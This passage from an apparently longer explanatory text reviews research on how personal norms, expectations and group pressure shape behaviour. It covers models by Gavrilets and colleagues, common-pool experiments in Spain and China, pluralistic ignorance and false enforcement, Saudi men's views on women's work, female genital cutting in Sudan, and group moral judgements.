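Gavrilets finds that if everyone has the same material optimum and there is no authority, all actions, norms and expectations eventually converge on that optimum, however much people differ in psychology. Suppose every villager profits most from 20 days of grazing, but they all start at 8, think 8 is right and expect it of one another. With the herder's weights, each grazes 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 days. Their norms then rise a little towards what they actually do, so they graze slightly more the next month. This continues until they all graze 20 days and think it right. If material payoffs do not matter and an authority promotes *G*, everyone converges on *G* instead.

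If people profit most from different choices, some of their differences persist. Suppose half the villagers profit most from 30 days and half from 10, but all have the same weights and rates of revision as the herder. In a large village, the two halves end up as follows.

| | Those who profit most from 30 days | Those who profit most from 10 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 21.3 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
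| Personal norm | 20.7 | 19.3 | 1.3 |
| Normative expectation | 20.3 | 19.7 | 0.5 |
| Empirical expectation | 20.04 | 19.96 | 0.1 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Gavrilets predicts this order in general, with people varying most in what they do, less in what they think right, and least in what they expect of others. He also concludes that people tend to internalise the ideas that benefit them most materially. This gives the self-interest hypothesis a psychological mechanism, in which people with different interests act differently and then come to approve of what they do. But in the equations, the herder dissents less over time, because she keeps moving towards the average.

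In *Authority matters*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2022) describe how people who are taught the same norm can continue to differ in their behaviour and values. In their model of food sharing, elders who can no longer hunt teach hunters to give away part of what they kill. The hunters differ in their attitudes to sharing and in how much they respond to the elders and to one another. The group settles into a mixture of people who share and value sharing, and people who do neither.

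Their general equation for attitudes shows why. Suppose sharing counts as 1 and not sharing as 0, half the hunters share, and the elders teach that everyone should. At each step, a hunter's attitude moves 0.2 of the distance towards his own conduct, 0.1 towards the group's average conduct and 0.1 towards the elders' teaching. If the hunters keep acting as they do, those who share settle at an attitude of 0.875 and those who don't at 0.375. The hunters who don't share have absorbed some of the teaching, but each refusal weakens its effect. Gavrilets and Richerson describe this kind of teaching as "hijacking" people's readiness to learn for the benefit of those in authority.

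### Experiments in Spain and China

*Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs* (Tverskoi, Guido and colleagues, 2023) fits the model to an experiment in Spain. *Co-evolution of behavior and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of that experiment in China and also analyses two Spanish experiments that used a different game. Each treatment began with 150 participants, of whom between 103 and 146 remained in the analysis after dropouts and exclusions. Participants played one round a day, each time in a new random group of six. In each round they also reported what they thought was the right action, what they thought others believed was right and what they expected others to do. The experimenters paid them for accurate answers to the last two questions.

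In the first game, which ran for 35 days, players shared a common pool resource, like a village pasture. Each player received 30 points a day and chose how many to spend on extracting the resource. The group earned most if everyone spent 14, but a player who cared only about money had reason to spend more. If she expected the others to spend *x̃* on average, her most profitable choice was 84 − 2.5*x̃*, up to the limit of 30. Everyone would be maximising their own earnings only if they all spent 24, and the group's gain from extraction would then be about half the possible maximum. In one of the two treatments, players saw a daily message that total profit was highest if each spent 14.

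In the second game, which ran for 28 days and only in Spain, groups of six faced a collective risk. Each player received 100 points a day, and the group had to contribute 300 in total to prevent a disaster. If it contributed less, players lost all their remaining points for that day with a probability of 0.9 or 0.6, which changed halfway through the game. A player who contributed a fair share of 50 points kept the other 50 if the group reached 300, but if nobody contributed, each player would keep only 10 or 40 points on average, depending on the risk.

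The researchers estimated the weights separately for each participant and then averaged them. Every factor had some influence, in the following order.

| Game and country | Largest weights | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Common pool, Spain | Personal norms and empirical expectations | Material payoff and normative expectations |
| Common pool, China | Personal norms and empirical expectations | Material payoff (smaller than in Spain) and normative expectations |
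| Collective risk, Spain | Personal norms | Material payoff, except in one treatment, where it was similar to the two expectations |

Personal norms and normative expectations had more weight in the collective-risk game than in the common-pool game. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest this was because an equal contribution of 50 was obviously right and players could lose everything. In the common-pool game without the message, it was harder to tell how much extraction was too much.

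In the common-pool game, Chinese participants extracted more than Spanish ones, although material payoffs influenced them less. Gavrilets and colleagues attribute this to conformity, since Chinese participants relied more on others' observed behaviour to form their expectations. But the participants were university students, and the two countries differ in many ways. *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which groups harvested a virtual forest. Only one of 16 Chinese groups and one of 15 Spanish groups converged on the maximum sustainable harvest. So differences in average psychology need not change whether the resource survives.

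### How much of the norm people adopted

The researchers also estimated the values towards which players' choices, norms and expectations were heading in the common-pool game.

| Treatment | Extraction | Personal norm | Normative expectation | Empirical expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, no message | 21.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Spain, message | 21.7 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| China, no message | 23.9 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
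| China, message | 22.8 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 22.5 |

Players took several points more than they thought right. On average, they also overestimated how much extraction others approved of, and this overestimate was largest in China with the message.

Without a message, the model predicts that personal norms will eventually reach 24, along with everything else in the model. In both Spain and China, they stopped well short of this. Gavrilets and colleagues attribute this to "stubborn" players, who changed their personal norm no more than twice in the whole experiment. There were 32 of them in Spain and 9 in China, and their norms averaged about 15. But they were too few to explain the whole gap between personal norms and average extraction. If everyone else's norm had matched average extraction, the stubborn players would have lowered the average norm by about 1.5 points in Spain and 0.7 in China,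 while the actual gaps were 4.2 and 3.5. The other players must also have resisted approving of what they did. The model's equations let norms follow conduct without resistance, which seems to be wrong for many people.

Stubborn players did not always act on their personal norms. In Spain, these norms strongly influenced them and they extracted less than others, whereas in China they mostly followed their expectations of others and extracted about as much as anyone else. A person can therefore keep a norm for weeks while it has little effect on her behaviour.

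The message had a similar effect. In China it lowered personal norms by 4.1 points but extraction by only 1.1, and in Spain it left average extraction unchanged. Tverskoi and colleagues found that the message made personal norms matter much less in players' decisions and conformity matter more. The players who most readily adopted the number it promoted as their personal norm were also the least likely to act on it. Among the 142 players in Spain who saw the message, it was the main influence on the personal norms of 7 of the 22 who based their decisions mostly on those norms, and of 74 of the 120 who did not. In China, the figures were 4 of 20 and 61 of 83. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that people who care little about their personal norms can adopt whatever number they are given.

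Players in Spain also reacted to the message in opposite ways, which the averages did not show. Those whom earlier tests had classed as prosocial or as rule-followers extracted less when they saw it, while individualists and rule-breakers extracted more. In China, none of these types extracted more. Gavrilets had predicted that messages could backfire in this game. If a message lowers a player's estimate of what the others will take from 24 to 22, her most profitable choice rises from 24 to 29. With a weight of 0.1 on material payoff and 0.3 on what others do, she would change her extraction by 0.1 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, a slight decrease. With a weight of 0.2 on each, she would take 0.6 more.

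In the test of rule-following, participants sorted 20 balls into two buckets. They earned 10 cents for each ball in the yellow bucket and 5 cents for each in the blue one, but the instructions said that the rule was to use the blue one. Of the 283 Spanish participants in the common-pool game, 121 obeyed more than three quarters of the time and 83 less than a quarter. Most were therefore near one extreme or the other, whereas Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations usually produced intermediate levels of internalisation. These results may be compatible, because obeying the rule cost the same 5 cents for every ball, so a person who had internalised it moderately might obey every time or never.

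### Other evidence on personal norms

In the study by Bašić and Verrina, personal norms also helped to predict choices. Participants had stated these norms weeks before the games, so they could not have been excusing a choice they had just made. But the study covered only four weeks, with no feedback from other players, so it cannot show how norms change through experience.

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, reviewed games that people play once and anonymously, and concluded that preferences for following personal norms explain unselfish choices better than concern about how much money others receive. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People are more likely to accept 2 units out of 10 if the proposer's only other option was to offer them nothing than if the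 only other option was an equal split. The money is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how people judge the offer.

Capraro and Perc also describe an experiment by Schram and Charness in which people deciding how much to give in a dictator game received advice from third parties about what they ought to do. The advice made them more generous only when others could see their choices, which is consistent with the idea that people follow some group norms mainly when they are being watched. In another experiment, people who first stated what they personally thought was morally right gave more in a dictator game, and the effect carried over to a second game. This is better evidence that personal norms influence behaviour than a correlation would be, because the researchers decided who would think about those norms.

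### A model of cultural tightness

In Gavrilets's 2021 model, lasting differences between people depend on their having different interests or not responding to one of the influences. Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues show in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) that a population can also split when everyone starts out the same and faces the same payoffs. They define cultural tightness as the degree to which people's behaviour matches widely held beliefs.

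In their model, two people have to clear a snowdrift that blocks a shared drive. Each benefits by *b* if it is cleared, and clearing it takes effort *c*, which they share if both help. Each chooses whether to help and what to profess about whether one should. A player's utility is the sum of her material payoff, weighted by 1 − ψ, and her "norm utility", weighted by ψ. Norm utility is itself the sum of coherence (practising what she professes), weighted by 1 − τ, and conformity (professing what others profess or do), weighted by τ.

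If these weights are fixed, the population can settle into a state where everyone professes that people should help, or one where everyone professes that they should not. Suppose *b* is 1/2, *c* is 1/3, ψ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5. People help 87.5% of the time in the first state and 12.5% in the second, compared with 50% if norms do not matter. If τ rises to 1 and people conform to what others profess, everyone can profess that helping is right and still help only half the time, as they would without the norm, because they gain nothing from practising what they preach.

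Zimmaro and colleagues then let the weights evolve, with players copying those who did better. Under some conditions the population split into two groups that differed in how often they helped, what they believed about helping, and how much they valued conformity over coherence. A harsher environment, in which cooperating required a greater sacrifice, could divide the population in this way while also making people's behaviour match widely held beliefs more closely.

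Beliefs in this model are public statements, so a villager who praises the quota in public but despises it privately counts as believing in it. The model therefore explains divisions in what people profess better than it explains private dissent. It also assumes that people can copy a successful neighbour's preference for conforming, which is much harder to observe than how often he shovels snow.

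### Whether stated norms are real norms

The main doubt about the experiments is whether people's stated norms influence their behaviour or only justify it. *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* found that only personal norms about one's own conduct predicted later cooperation, but it suggests that participants may have adjusted their norms beforehand to justify their coming choices. For example, a player who plans to take 20 points may report that 18 is reasonable. The large weight on personal norms would then partly reflect what players already intended to do.

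The players' answers count against the strongest version of this objection, that stated norms are only excuses. If they were, they should have matched what people did, but players kept saying that they took too much. In the collective-risk game, asking about beliefs before or after the decision made no significant difference to contributions. A milder version, that conduct can change the norm, is harder to rule out, and Gavrilets's equations assume it.

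Estimating the weights is also difficult because a person's norms and expectations tend to move together, and the researchers had at most 35 days of answers from which to separate their effects. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the true weights, so it works if people follow the equations. The tests do not show whether people follow them, and some players clearly did not. Nineteen people in Spain and nine in China followed the message at first and then abruptly increased their extraction, apparently once they saw that others were not complying. A weighted average does not describe such a reversal well.

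The experiments also excluded most of the factors that earlier theories use to explain norms. Players could not punish anyone, choose their partners, build a reputation or favour relatives. Gavrilets and colleagues did this deliberately, so that cooperation would have to come from personal norms and social influence. Their results therefore do not show why people evolved to have personal norms. The stakes were also small, as players in the common-pool game earned an average of about €32 over 35 days.

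Moral rules often forbid acts as well as set amounts. A herder who thinks 8 days of grazing is right may settle for 11.8, but one who thinks it wrong to poison a neighbour's cattle will not use a small dose just because others use a larger one. The players also had no history with the resource or with each other. In the village, a family may have kept to the quota for generations or lost a cow in a quarrel over it, and a child may learn as much from stories about this as from what the neighbours do.

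## Norms that persist although many members privately reject them

In the common-pool experiments, players on average overestimated how much extraction the others approved of. In a village, a similar mistake can keep a rule in force after most households have turned against it, because each household expects to be in a small minority and so doesn't complain.

In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) traces the term to the psychologist Floyd Allport and quotes a later summary: "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes."

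A secret ballot would help distinguish pluralistic ignorance from situations that look the same from outside. Suppose 24 of the 30 households vote against the grazing quota. If they had merely misjudged one another's views, the result will surprise them, and they may soon drop the quota. If they are being coerced, they already know that most of them hate the quota, but they obey because the largest landowner would otherwise refuse to lend them oxen, so the ballot would change nothing. In a simple disagreement, 15 households favour the quota, 15 oppose it, and everyone already knows roughly how many are on each side.

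Hypocrisy is also different, because it is a mismatch between one person's words and deeds. A man who publicly praises the quota but secretly grazes extra cows is a hypocrite even if he knows exactly what his neighbours think. But widespread hypocrisy can produce pluralistic ignorance, since each person's public praise misleads the others. In a 1932 study, Schank observed members of a religious community who publicly endorsed norms against gambling, smoking and drinking but broke them in private.

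### How people misjudge one another

Pluralistic ignorance can arise from learning habits that usually serve people well, such as copying the majority. Suppose three households each have a 70% chance of independently working out how many cows the pasture can bear. A newcomer who follows the majority will be right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). But if the second and third households copy the first, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and the newcomer cannot tell that they copied. Economists call this herd behaviour. It spreads practices that people are unsure about, and everyone may sincerely accept the result.

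In pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, people think a rule is bad but follow it because they mistakenly believe that others support it and would disapprove if they broke it. The mistake comes from inferring people's private beliefs from their public behaviour, which psychologists have found people tend to do. Suppose the village has ten customs and most households sincerely support nine of them. A newcomer who takes obedience as a sign of support will be right about nine and wrong about the tenth, and she cannot tell from her neighbours' behaviour which one that is. Selection can favour this habit of inference because it is usually right, just as harmful norms can spread along with useful ones in Gintis's account.

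People also know more about their own reluctance than about anyone else's. The herder resents turning a cow back from the pasture, but she sees only that the household next door does the same, not whether they resent it too. Prentice and Miller (1993) found that American students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students to be. O'Gorman's research found that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly exaggerated other whites' support for racial segregation.

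Some norms that many members privately reject were once popular. If people's opinions change but their behaviour does not, others will keep inferring the old opinions from the behaviour. Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences*, study this kind of change with a game in which players want to act on their own preferences but also to conform to the majority.

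### Why people enforce a rule they dislike

A norm sustained only by pluralistic ignorance should be fragile. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone admires the emperor's nonexistent clothes until a child laughs at him. If the households are silent only because each misjudges the rest, one outspoken herder might end the quota. But in many real cases people punish the dissenter, and some of the punishers may secretly agree with her.

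Centola and colleagues suggest that people engage in *false enforcement*, publicly enforcing a norm they privately reject, to look sincere. True believers in a norm despise people who follow it only to win approval. Those who obey without conviction therefore worry about being exposed, and scolding someone else makes them look like believers. This gives people a reason to punish others for breaking a harmful rule, which earlier models of punishment had left unexplained.

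In their computer model, 1,000 agents live on a grid and each responds only to its eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always comply with the norm. The rest are disbelievers, who oppose it with a strength of conviction *S* that varies evenly between 0 and 0.38. Let *P* be the share of an agent's neighbours who enforce compliance minus the share who enforce the opposite. A disbeliever

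- complies if *P* > *S*;
- also enforces the norm if *P* > *S* + *K*,

where *K* is the cost of enforcing, set at 0.125. Agents who act on their real opinion enforce that opinion if *S* × *W* > *K*, where *W* is the share of neighbours acting against it. True believers have an *S* of 1, so they start enforcing when two of their eight neighbours deviate. A disbeliever of average conviction (0.19) does not push back until about two thirds of her neighbours comply.

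From these rules, one can work out how disbelievers respond when some of their neighbours enforce the norm and none enforce the opposite.

| Neighbours enforcing the norm | Pressure (*P*) | Disbelievers who comply | Disbelievers who also enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 100% | 99% |

In a simulation by Centola and colleagues, a lone true believer could make a third of his neighbours comply with a norm, but none of them would put pressure on anyone else. The norm did not spread when five true believers were scattered at random among 995 disbelievers, but it usually spread to the whole population when the believers lived next to one another. Disbelievers with three believers for neighbours began to enforce the norm, which added to the pressure on those further out. Once everyone complied,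 the true believers stopped enforcing the norm because they no longer needed to. Adding an equal number of opponents with unshakeable convictions did not prevent the norm from spreading.

If every agent could see every other, five believers would create a pressure of only 0.005, far too little to make any disbeliever enforce the norm. In that case, the norm spread only when true believers made up about a third of the population. When Centola and colleagues replaced more than about 1% of local ties with random ones that linked distant neighbourhoods, fewer disbelievers enforced the norm, and above 10% it no longer spread. Neighbouring agents then had fewer neighbours in common, so a cluster of enforcers could no longer put enough pressure on the agents just beyond it.

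The norm could also collapse because people came to believe in it. In one version, disbelievers who had enforced the norm for long enough became sincere believers. They no longer had any disbelief to hide, and their convictions were too weak to make them enforce it on principle, so they stopped enforcing the norm. Pressure on the remaining disbelievers fell, and two thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply. In most accounts of internalisation, sincere belief instead makes a norm more secure.

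The model shows that false enforcement could sustain a norm that benefits almost nobody, which self-interested enforcement cannot easily explain. But Centola and colleagues assumed that people enforce norms to look sincere. They also left out private conversation, which may make small communities better informed than large ones. They cite Kitts's (2003) study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, in which residents overestimated support for the dietary rules. Residents judged that support more accurately where local ties were strong, because people admitted to close friends that they broke the rules.

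### Wine tasting and a nonsense essay

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested the model's assumptions about behaviour in three experiments with students. In the first, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, but the experimenters had added vinegar to the third. Each student believed that five others were rating the wines over a computer network, although the computer generated their answers. Four of these supposed tasters went first and gave the first wine As and Bs, the identical second wine Cs and Ds, and the vinegary one Cs. The student went next, and then the fifth supposed taster dissented by giving the first two wines the same high grade.

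Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 rated the second wine below the first. All the students then graded one another's skill as tasters, either anonymously or in public. Those who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter higher than the majority when grading anonymously, but lower when grading in public. Those who had not gone along graded the dissenter higher in both conditions.

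The second experiment replaced the wine with an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The experimenters told 76 students that a Harvard professor had written it. Students who rated it privately gave it 1.56 on average, on a scale where an A is 4 and a C is 2. Those who rated it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it 2.73. As in the first experiment, students who had praised the essay graded the others who praised it higher than the lone critic when their grades were public, but about the same when their grades were private.

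False enforcement is only useful if it deceives people. In the third experiment, 45 students read about a person who had praised the essay in a group and then graded the other members. The students guessed, on ten-point scales, what that person privately thought of the essay. The average guess was 7.73 when the person had marked down a critic and 6.31 when the person had graded everyone equally. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this argument implies groups will enforce norms for as long as they have insecure members who want to seem committed.

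These experiments support the idea that people sometimes enforce a view they doubt, but the samples were small. The 27 students who conformed in the first experiment were split between two conditions, leaving about 14 in each. Students also chose whether to conform, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some may have enforced the view only to avoid contradicting themselves in front of others. Students lost nothing by enforcing it, and a bad grade for a stranger is a much milder punishment than a beating or a lost friendship.

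It is also uncertain how far the results apply to moral convictions. In a pilot study, 18 students ignored a majority that praised the vinegary wine. Willer and colleagues conclude that false enforcement may require people to have some doubt about their own view, unless the pressure is intense. A herder who suspects that the quota is unfair might therefore be more willing to scold her neighbour to look loyal than one who is certain of it.

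### Saudi men and women's work

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for pluralistic ignorance in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives work. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. Each man knew, on average, half of the others in his group. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, and the one who best guessed the others' answers won a gift card.

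Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that 63% of the others in the room agreed, and 72% of them guessed too low. Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, but it does not fully meet the strict definition, because most of the men knew that a majority supported women's work and only underestimated its size (the median guess was 67%). The underestimate can still influence a man who cares what his critics think, because if he made the average guess, he would expect about 11 of 29 other men to disapprove when only about 4 did.

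The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their group had agreed. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and reached about three quarters of them.

| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
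| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in employment. The information raised sign-ups from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had guessed too low, but made no significant difference among those who had guessed too high. We would expect this pattern if the correction itself mattered, although the study was too small to establish that the effects in the two groups differed. The later results also rely on husbands' reports about their wives.

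In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work interviewing people, by telephone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's right to work outside the home. Of the women who were not told this, 18% chose the mall job. The information raised that share by 15 percentage points, and it raised the share who turned up for the mall job from 15% to about 26%. The attendance figures come from the company's records rather than self-reports.

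In a 2020 survey of 703 married Saudi men, 84% supported women's right to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that 56% did. Men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives guessed nearly right, while those who rarely discussed it were far off. Like the vegetarian cooperatives, this suggests that familiarity corrects mistakes about others' opinions only on subjects that people talk about.

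*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh that used the same questions about women's work. Both sexes underestimated support for it, much as the married men had. Three further questions about how women's work affects the family produced markedly different patterns. So people can misjudge their society's opinion on whether women may work without misjudging its opinion on every related question. It is also uncertain whether correcting such mistakes would change behaviour elsewhere, and the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms* calls for more research on this.

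### Female genital cutting in Sudan

Some parents may continue a harmful custom even when they judge one another's views correctly. Female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of the external genitals for non-medical reasons, is usually done to young girls. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie proposed that it persists as a marriage convention, in which parents have their daughters cut because other families want cut wives for their sons. Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, say the model attributes the custom's persistence to the serious social disadvantages that uncut women face.

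Suppose female genital cutting harms a girl by 3 units and failing to marry would harm her by 10. If a share *p* of families cut their daughters and refuse uncut brides, an uncut girl loses 10*p* units on average. Parents who want the best for their daughter will therefore cut her if 10*p* is greater than 3, that is, if *p* is above 30%. If 40% of families cut, the others have reason to join them until everyone does, but if only 20% do, those families have reason to stop. Once everyone cuts, all the parents may hate the custom and know that their neighbours hate it too, but a family that stops alone would leave its daughter worse off.

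The theory predicts that in most communities either nearly all families will practise cutting or nearly none will. Attitudes should follow the same pattern, because families in the same marriage market face the same incentives. The theory also suggests a remedy, because if more than 70% of families publicly declare together that they will stop, the rest should follow without further persuasion. Organisations that campaign against cutting have used such declarations.

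Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested the prediction in 45 communities in Gezira state, Sudan. Quartz's *We don't really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters* describes how they estimated cutting rates. Families usually have a girl cut in the summer before she starts primary school and paint her feet with henna to show it. The researchers visited schools at the start of term and counted girls who had henna on their feet or said they had been cut or "purified".

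Cutting rates in the communities were intermediate, and families who cut their daughters lived next to families who did not. Attitudes also varied widely within communities. In the World Economic Forum's *What will it take to end FGM?* (2015), Efferson says that pressures to be alike may exist to some extent, but that other influences vary tremendously between families.

These results count strongly against a theory in which all families face the same tipping point, but they do not rule out social influence. If 40% of families would always cut, 40% never would, and 20% followed the majority, the rate could settle at 40% or 60%, even though a fifth of families were behaving as Mackie described. A village may also contain several groups that marry among themselves and have different customs. And if some families wait until a girl is older, the school survey would count their daughters as uncut.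 The marriage incentive may be stronger in other places. Wagner (2013) analysed 13 African countries and found that cut women were 40% more likely to marry, although families who favour cutting may differ in other ways that affect marriage.

The results matter for public declarations against cutting because the families who take part may already have wanted to stop. According to a University of Zurich summary, Vogt argues that a declaration might have little effect on the others, who have important private reasons for cutting. But the study did not compare ways of ending the custom, and Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that it could not show that one intervention works better than another.

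Vogt, Mohmmed Zaid and colleagues (2016) then tried to make use of the disagreement by producing films about an extended family whose members argue over whether to continue cutting. In two experiments described by Nature Asia, they randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the film. The first experiment involved 189 people in 5 communities, and the second 7,729 people in 122. The films improved attitudes towards uncut girls, and the version that showed disagreement about both values and marriage prospects had the most lasting effect.

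"Lasting" here means about a week at most, because the researchers measured each person's attitude only once, either immediately after the film or about a week later. They did not measure whether families cut fewer girls. The films changed viewers' own attitudes, whereas the Saudi experiment told men what other people thought. Telling people what others think should help most where a majority already rejects a norm but doesn't realise it is the majority. Where families sincerely disagree, it might only show parents how many of their neighbours favour cutting.

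### How far to trust private answers

Saudi men's households were a poor guide to their values. In the national survey, 82% said that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but only 4% had a wife who did. In Sudan, the World Economic Forum's article puts the share of women who have undergone cutting at up to 88%, which could wrongly suggest that every village had a rule requiring it. In both countries, researchers learned more by asking people or observing individual families, although people can also mislead researchers about their views.

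Bursztyn and colleagues used a *list experiment* to check whether embarrassment had created the apparent support. Some men in the national survey saw three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same three plus the statement about women's work. The second group agreed with 0.8 more statements on average, which implies that 80% of the men supported the added statement. No one could tell which statements a particular man accepted, unless he agreed with all or none. The estimate was close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly, so embarrassment probably did not create the apparent support. However, a list experiment cannot show which individuals lied, so it is of little use for comparing a person's real opinion with his own guess about others.

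Careless guessing may account for some of the gap between actual support in Saudi Arabia and what men guessed it was. When true support is 87%, a guess can be at most 13 points too high but up to 87 points too low, so even careless guesses would be too low on average. Careless guessing is a weaker explanation for why learning the true figure raised sign-ups among men who had guessed too low.

For the film study, Vogt and colleagues used an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words or images on a computer. According to idw, a German science news service, the test was meant to detect attitudes that adults might not want to reveal, and the researchers kept participants anonymous. But a quick association can differ from a moral judgement, since a mother may associate uncut girls with shame because she has often heard gossip about them, and still believe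 that cutting is wrong.

The wording of a question also limits what we can conclude from the answer. A man who thinks women should be *allowed* to work outside the home may not want his own wife to do so. Even among the men who learned how widely others agreed, about two thirds took the $5 gift card instead of the job service. Some may have feared gossip, some may have had wives who already worked from home, and others may have supported women's right to work outside the home but hoped their own wives would not use it.

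## How moral judgements change when people decide together

The Saudi men in the Riyadh hotel each answered alone, on a phone, but people often have to settle a moral question together and then act on the answer. Suppose a cattle disease reaches the herder's village, and killing one household's herd would probably save everybody else's. Most villagers might say, if asked separately, that it would be wrong to ruin an innocent household, but then agree at a meeting to kill the herd.

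Killing the herd is the *utilitarian choice*, the option in a moral dilemma that harms some people in order to save more. A villager makes a *deontological choice* if they refuse because they believe nobody may destroy an innocent household's living, whatever the benefit. Most experiments comparing group and individual moral judgement use such dilemmas. Some have found that groups favour the utilitarian choice more than their members do individually, while others have found the reverse or no shift.

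### Why a verdict can differ from the members' views

People may change their judgements in a group because they learn from each other's reasons. Someone at the meeting may point out that the disease has already reached the shared well, so killing the herd would save nothing. Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, cites several studies in which people who reflected more made more utilitarian choices, and infers that discussion could have the same effect. People persuaded by a good argument should still hold their new view in private after the meeting, since the argument is just as good then.

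People may also conform, meaning they change their answer just because they know what others think. If they do so to avoid disapproval, they should return to their own view once they are alone, but if they treat the others' opinions as evidence, the change should last. Either way, the group's verdict should move towards what the majority already thought.

Deciding together also spreads responsibility. In the model in *Guilt in Voting and Public Good Games* (Rothenhäusler, Schweizer and Szech, 2017), each supporter of a morally difficult decision feels less guilt as the number of supporters rises. Suppose killing the herd is worth 4 units to each villager on a committee of three, and brings 9 units of guilt that its supporters share equally. A lone supporter would bear all 9 and does better to vote against, but if all three support it, each bears only 3 and gains by voting in favour. *Moral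 Transgressions by Groups* (2020) reports an experiment in which groups of three voted on a moral transgression under different rules. Members voted for the transgression more often when it needed more votes to pass. This was true even of members whose own vote decided the outcome, who could not have relied on others to approve it. Further treatments indicated that both shared guilt and a wish to vote with the others contributed.

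Concern for reputation could make a group less willing to sacrifice one person to save many. Keshmirian describes research in which people trusted those who refused to make such a sacrifice, and in which participants gave more deontological answers when somebody was watching. But people also see those who make utilitarian choices as logical, competent and suited to leadership, so someone who wants to lead the group might argue for the sacrifice.

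As with the vote on fining the neighbour, the decision rule can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. If a share *p* of villagers favours killing the herd, the probability that a committee of three chosen at random has a majority in favour is *p*²(3 − 2*p*). This is 35% when *p* is 40%, and 10% when *p* is 20%. Majority voting therefore makes the more common view more likely to win than it would be if one villager chosen at random decided.

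| Process | Group's verdict, compared with members' first views | Members' private views afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of reasons | More utilitarian | Stay changed |
| Conformity to avoid disapproval | Closer to the majority | Return to the first view |
| Conformity because others' views are evidence | Closer to the majority | Stay changed |
| Shared responsibility and less stress | More utilitarian | Return to the first view |
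| Concern for reputation | Usually less utilitarian | Return to the first view |
| Majority rule alone | Closer to the majority | Never changed |

The last column matters most for the gap between personal and collective judgements. The gap closes when a group persuades its members but stays the same when they only comply. To tell persuasion from compliance, researchers have to question people alone before and after the discussion.

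### More utilitarian groups in Munich

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared moral judgements made alone and in groups in two experiments. In the first, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five came to a laboratory in Munich. Each read 16 stories in which somebody broke a moral norm to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist discovers that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet to protect a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs. Participants first rated alone how acceptable each decision was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). Their group then discussed half of the stories for three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each one. Afterwards, everyone rated all 16 alone again.

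Members' first private ratings of the stories they would discuss averaged 3.99, and the groups' ratings averaged 4.25. In the statistical model, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 45% higher for groups. Groups' ratings were no more utilitarian than those of their most utilitarian members, which averaged 4.76. When members rated the stories alone again, their ratings were no different from their first ones, whether or not they had discussed the story.

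This pattern is hard to explain by persuasion, because its effect should have lasted, or by a wish to seem principled, because that should have lowered the groups' ratings. Keshmirian and her co-authors concluded that people find it less stressful to approve of breaking a norm when they are in a group. They had not preregistered this hypothesis, so they ran a second experiment to test it.

In that experiment, 70 people in 15 groups met by video call and judged eight of the stories, which the researchers had chosen based on the size of their effects in the first experiment. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. Only the difference between the first two ratings was statistically significant. The final rating fell between the other two, so members may have kept part of the group's view.

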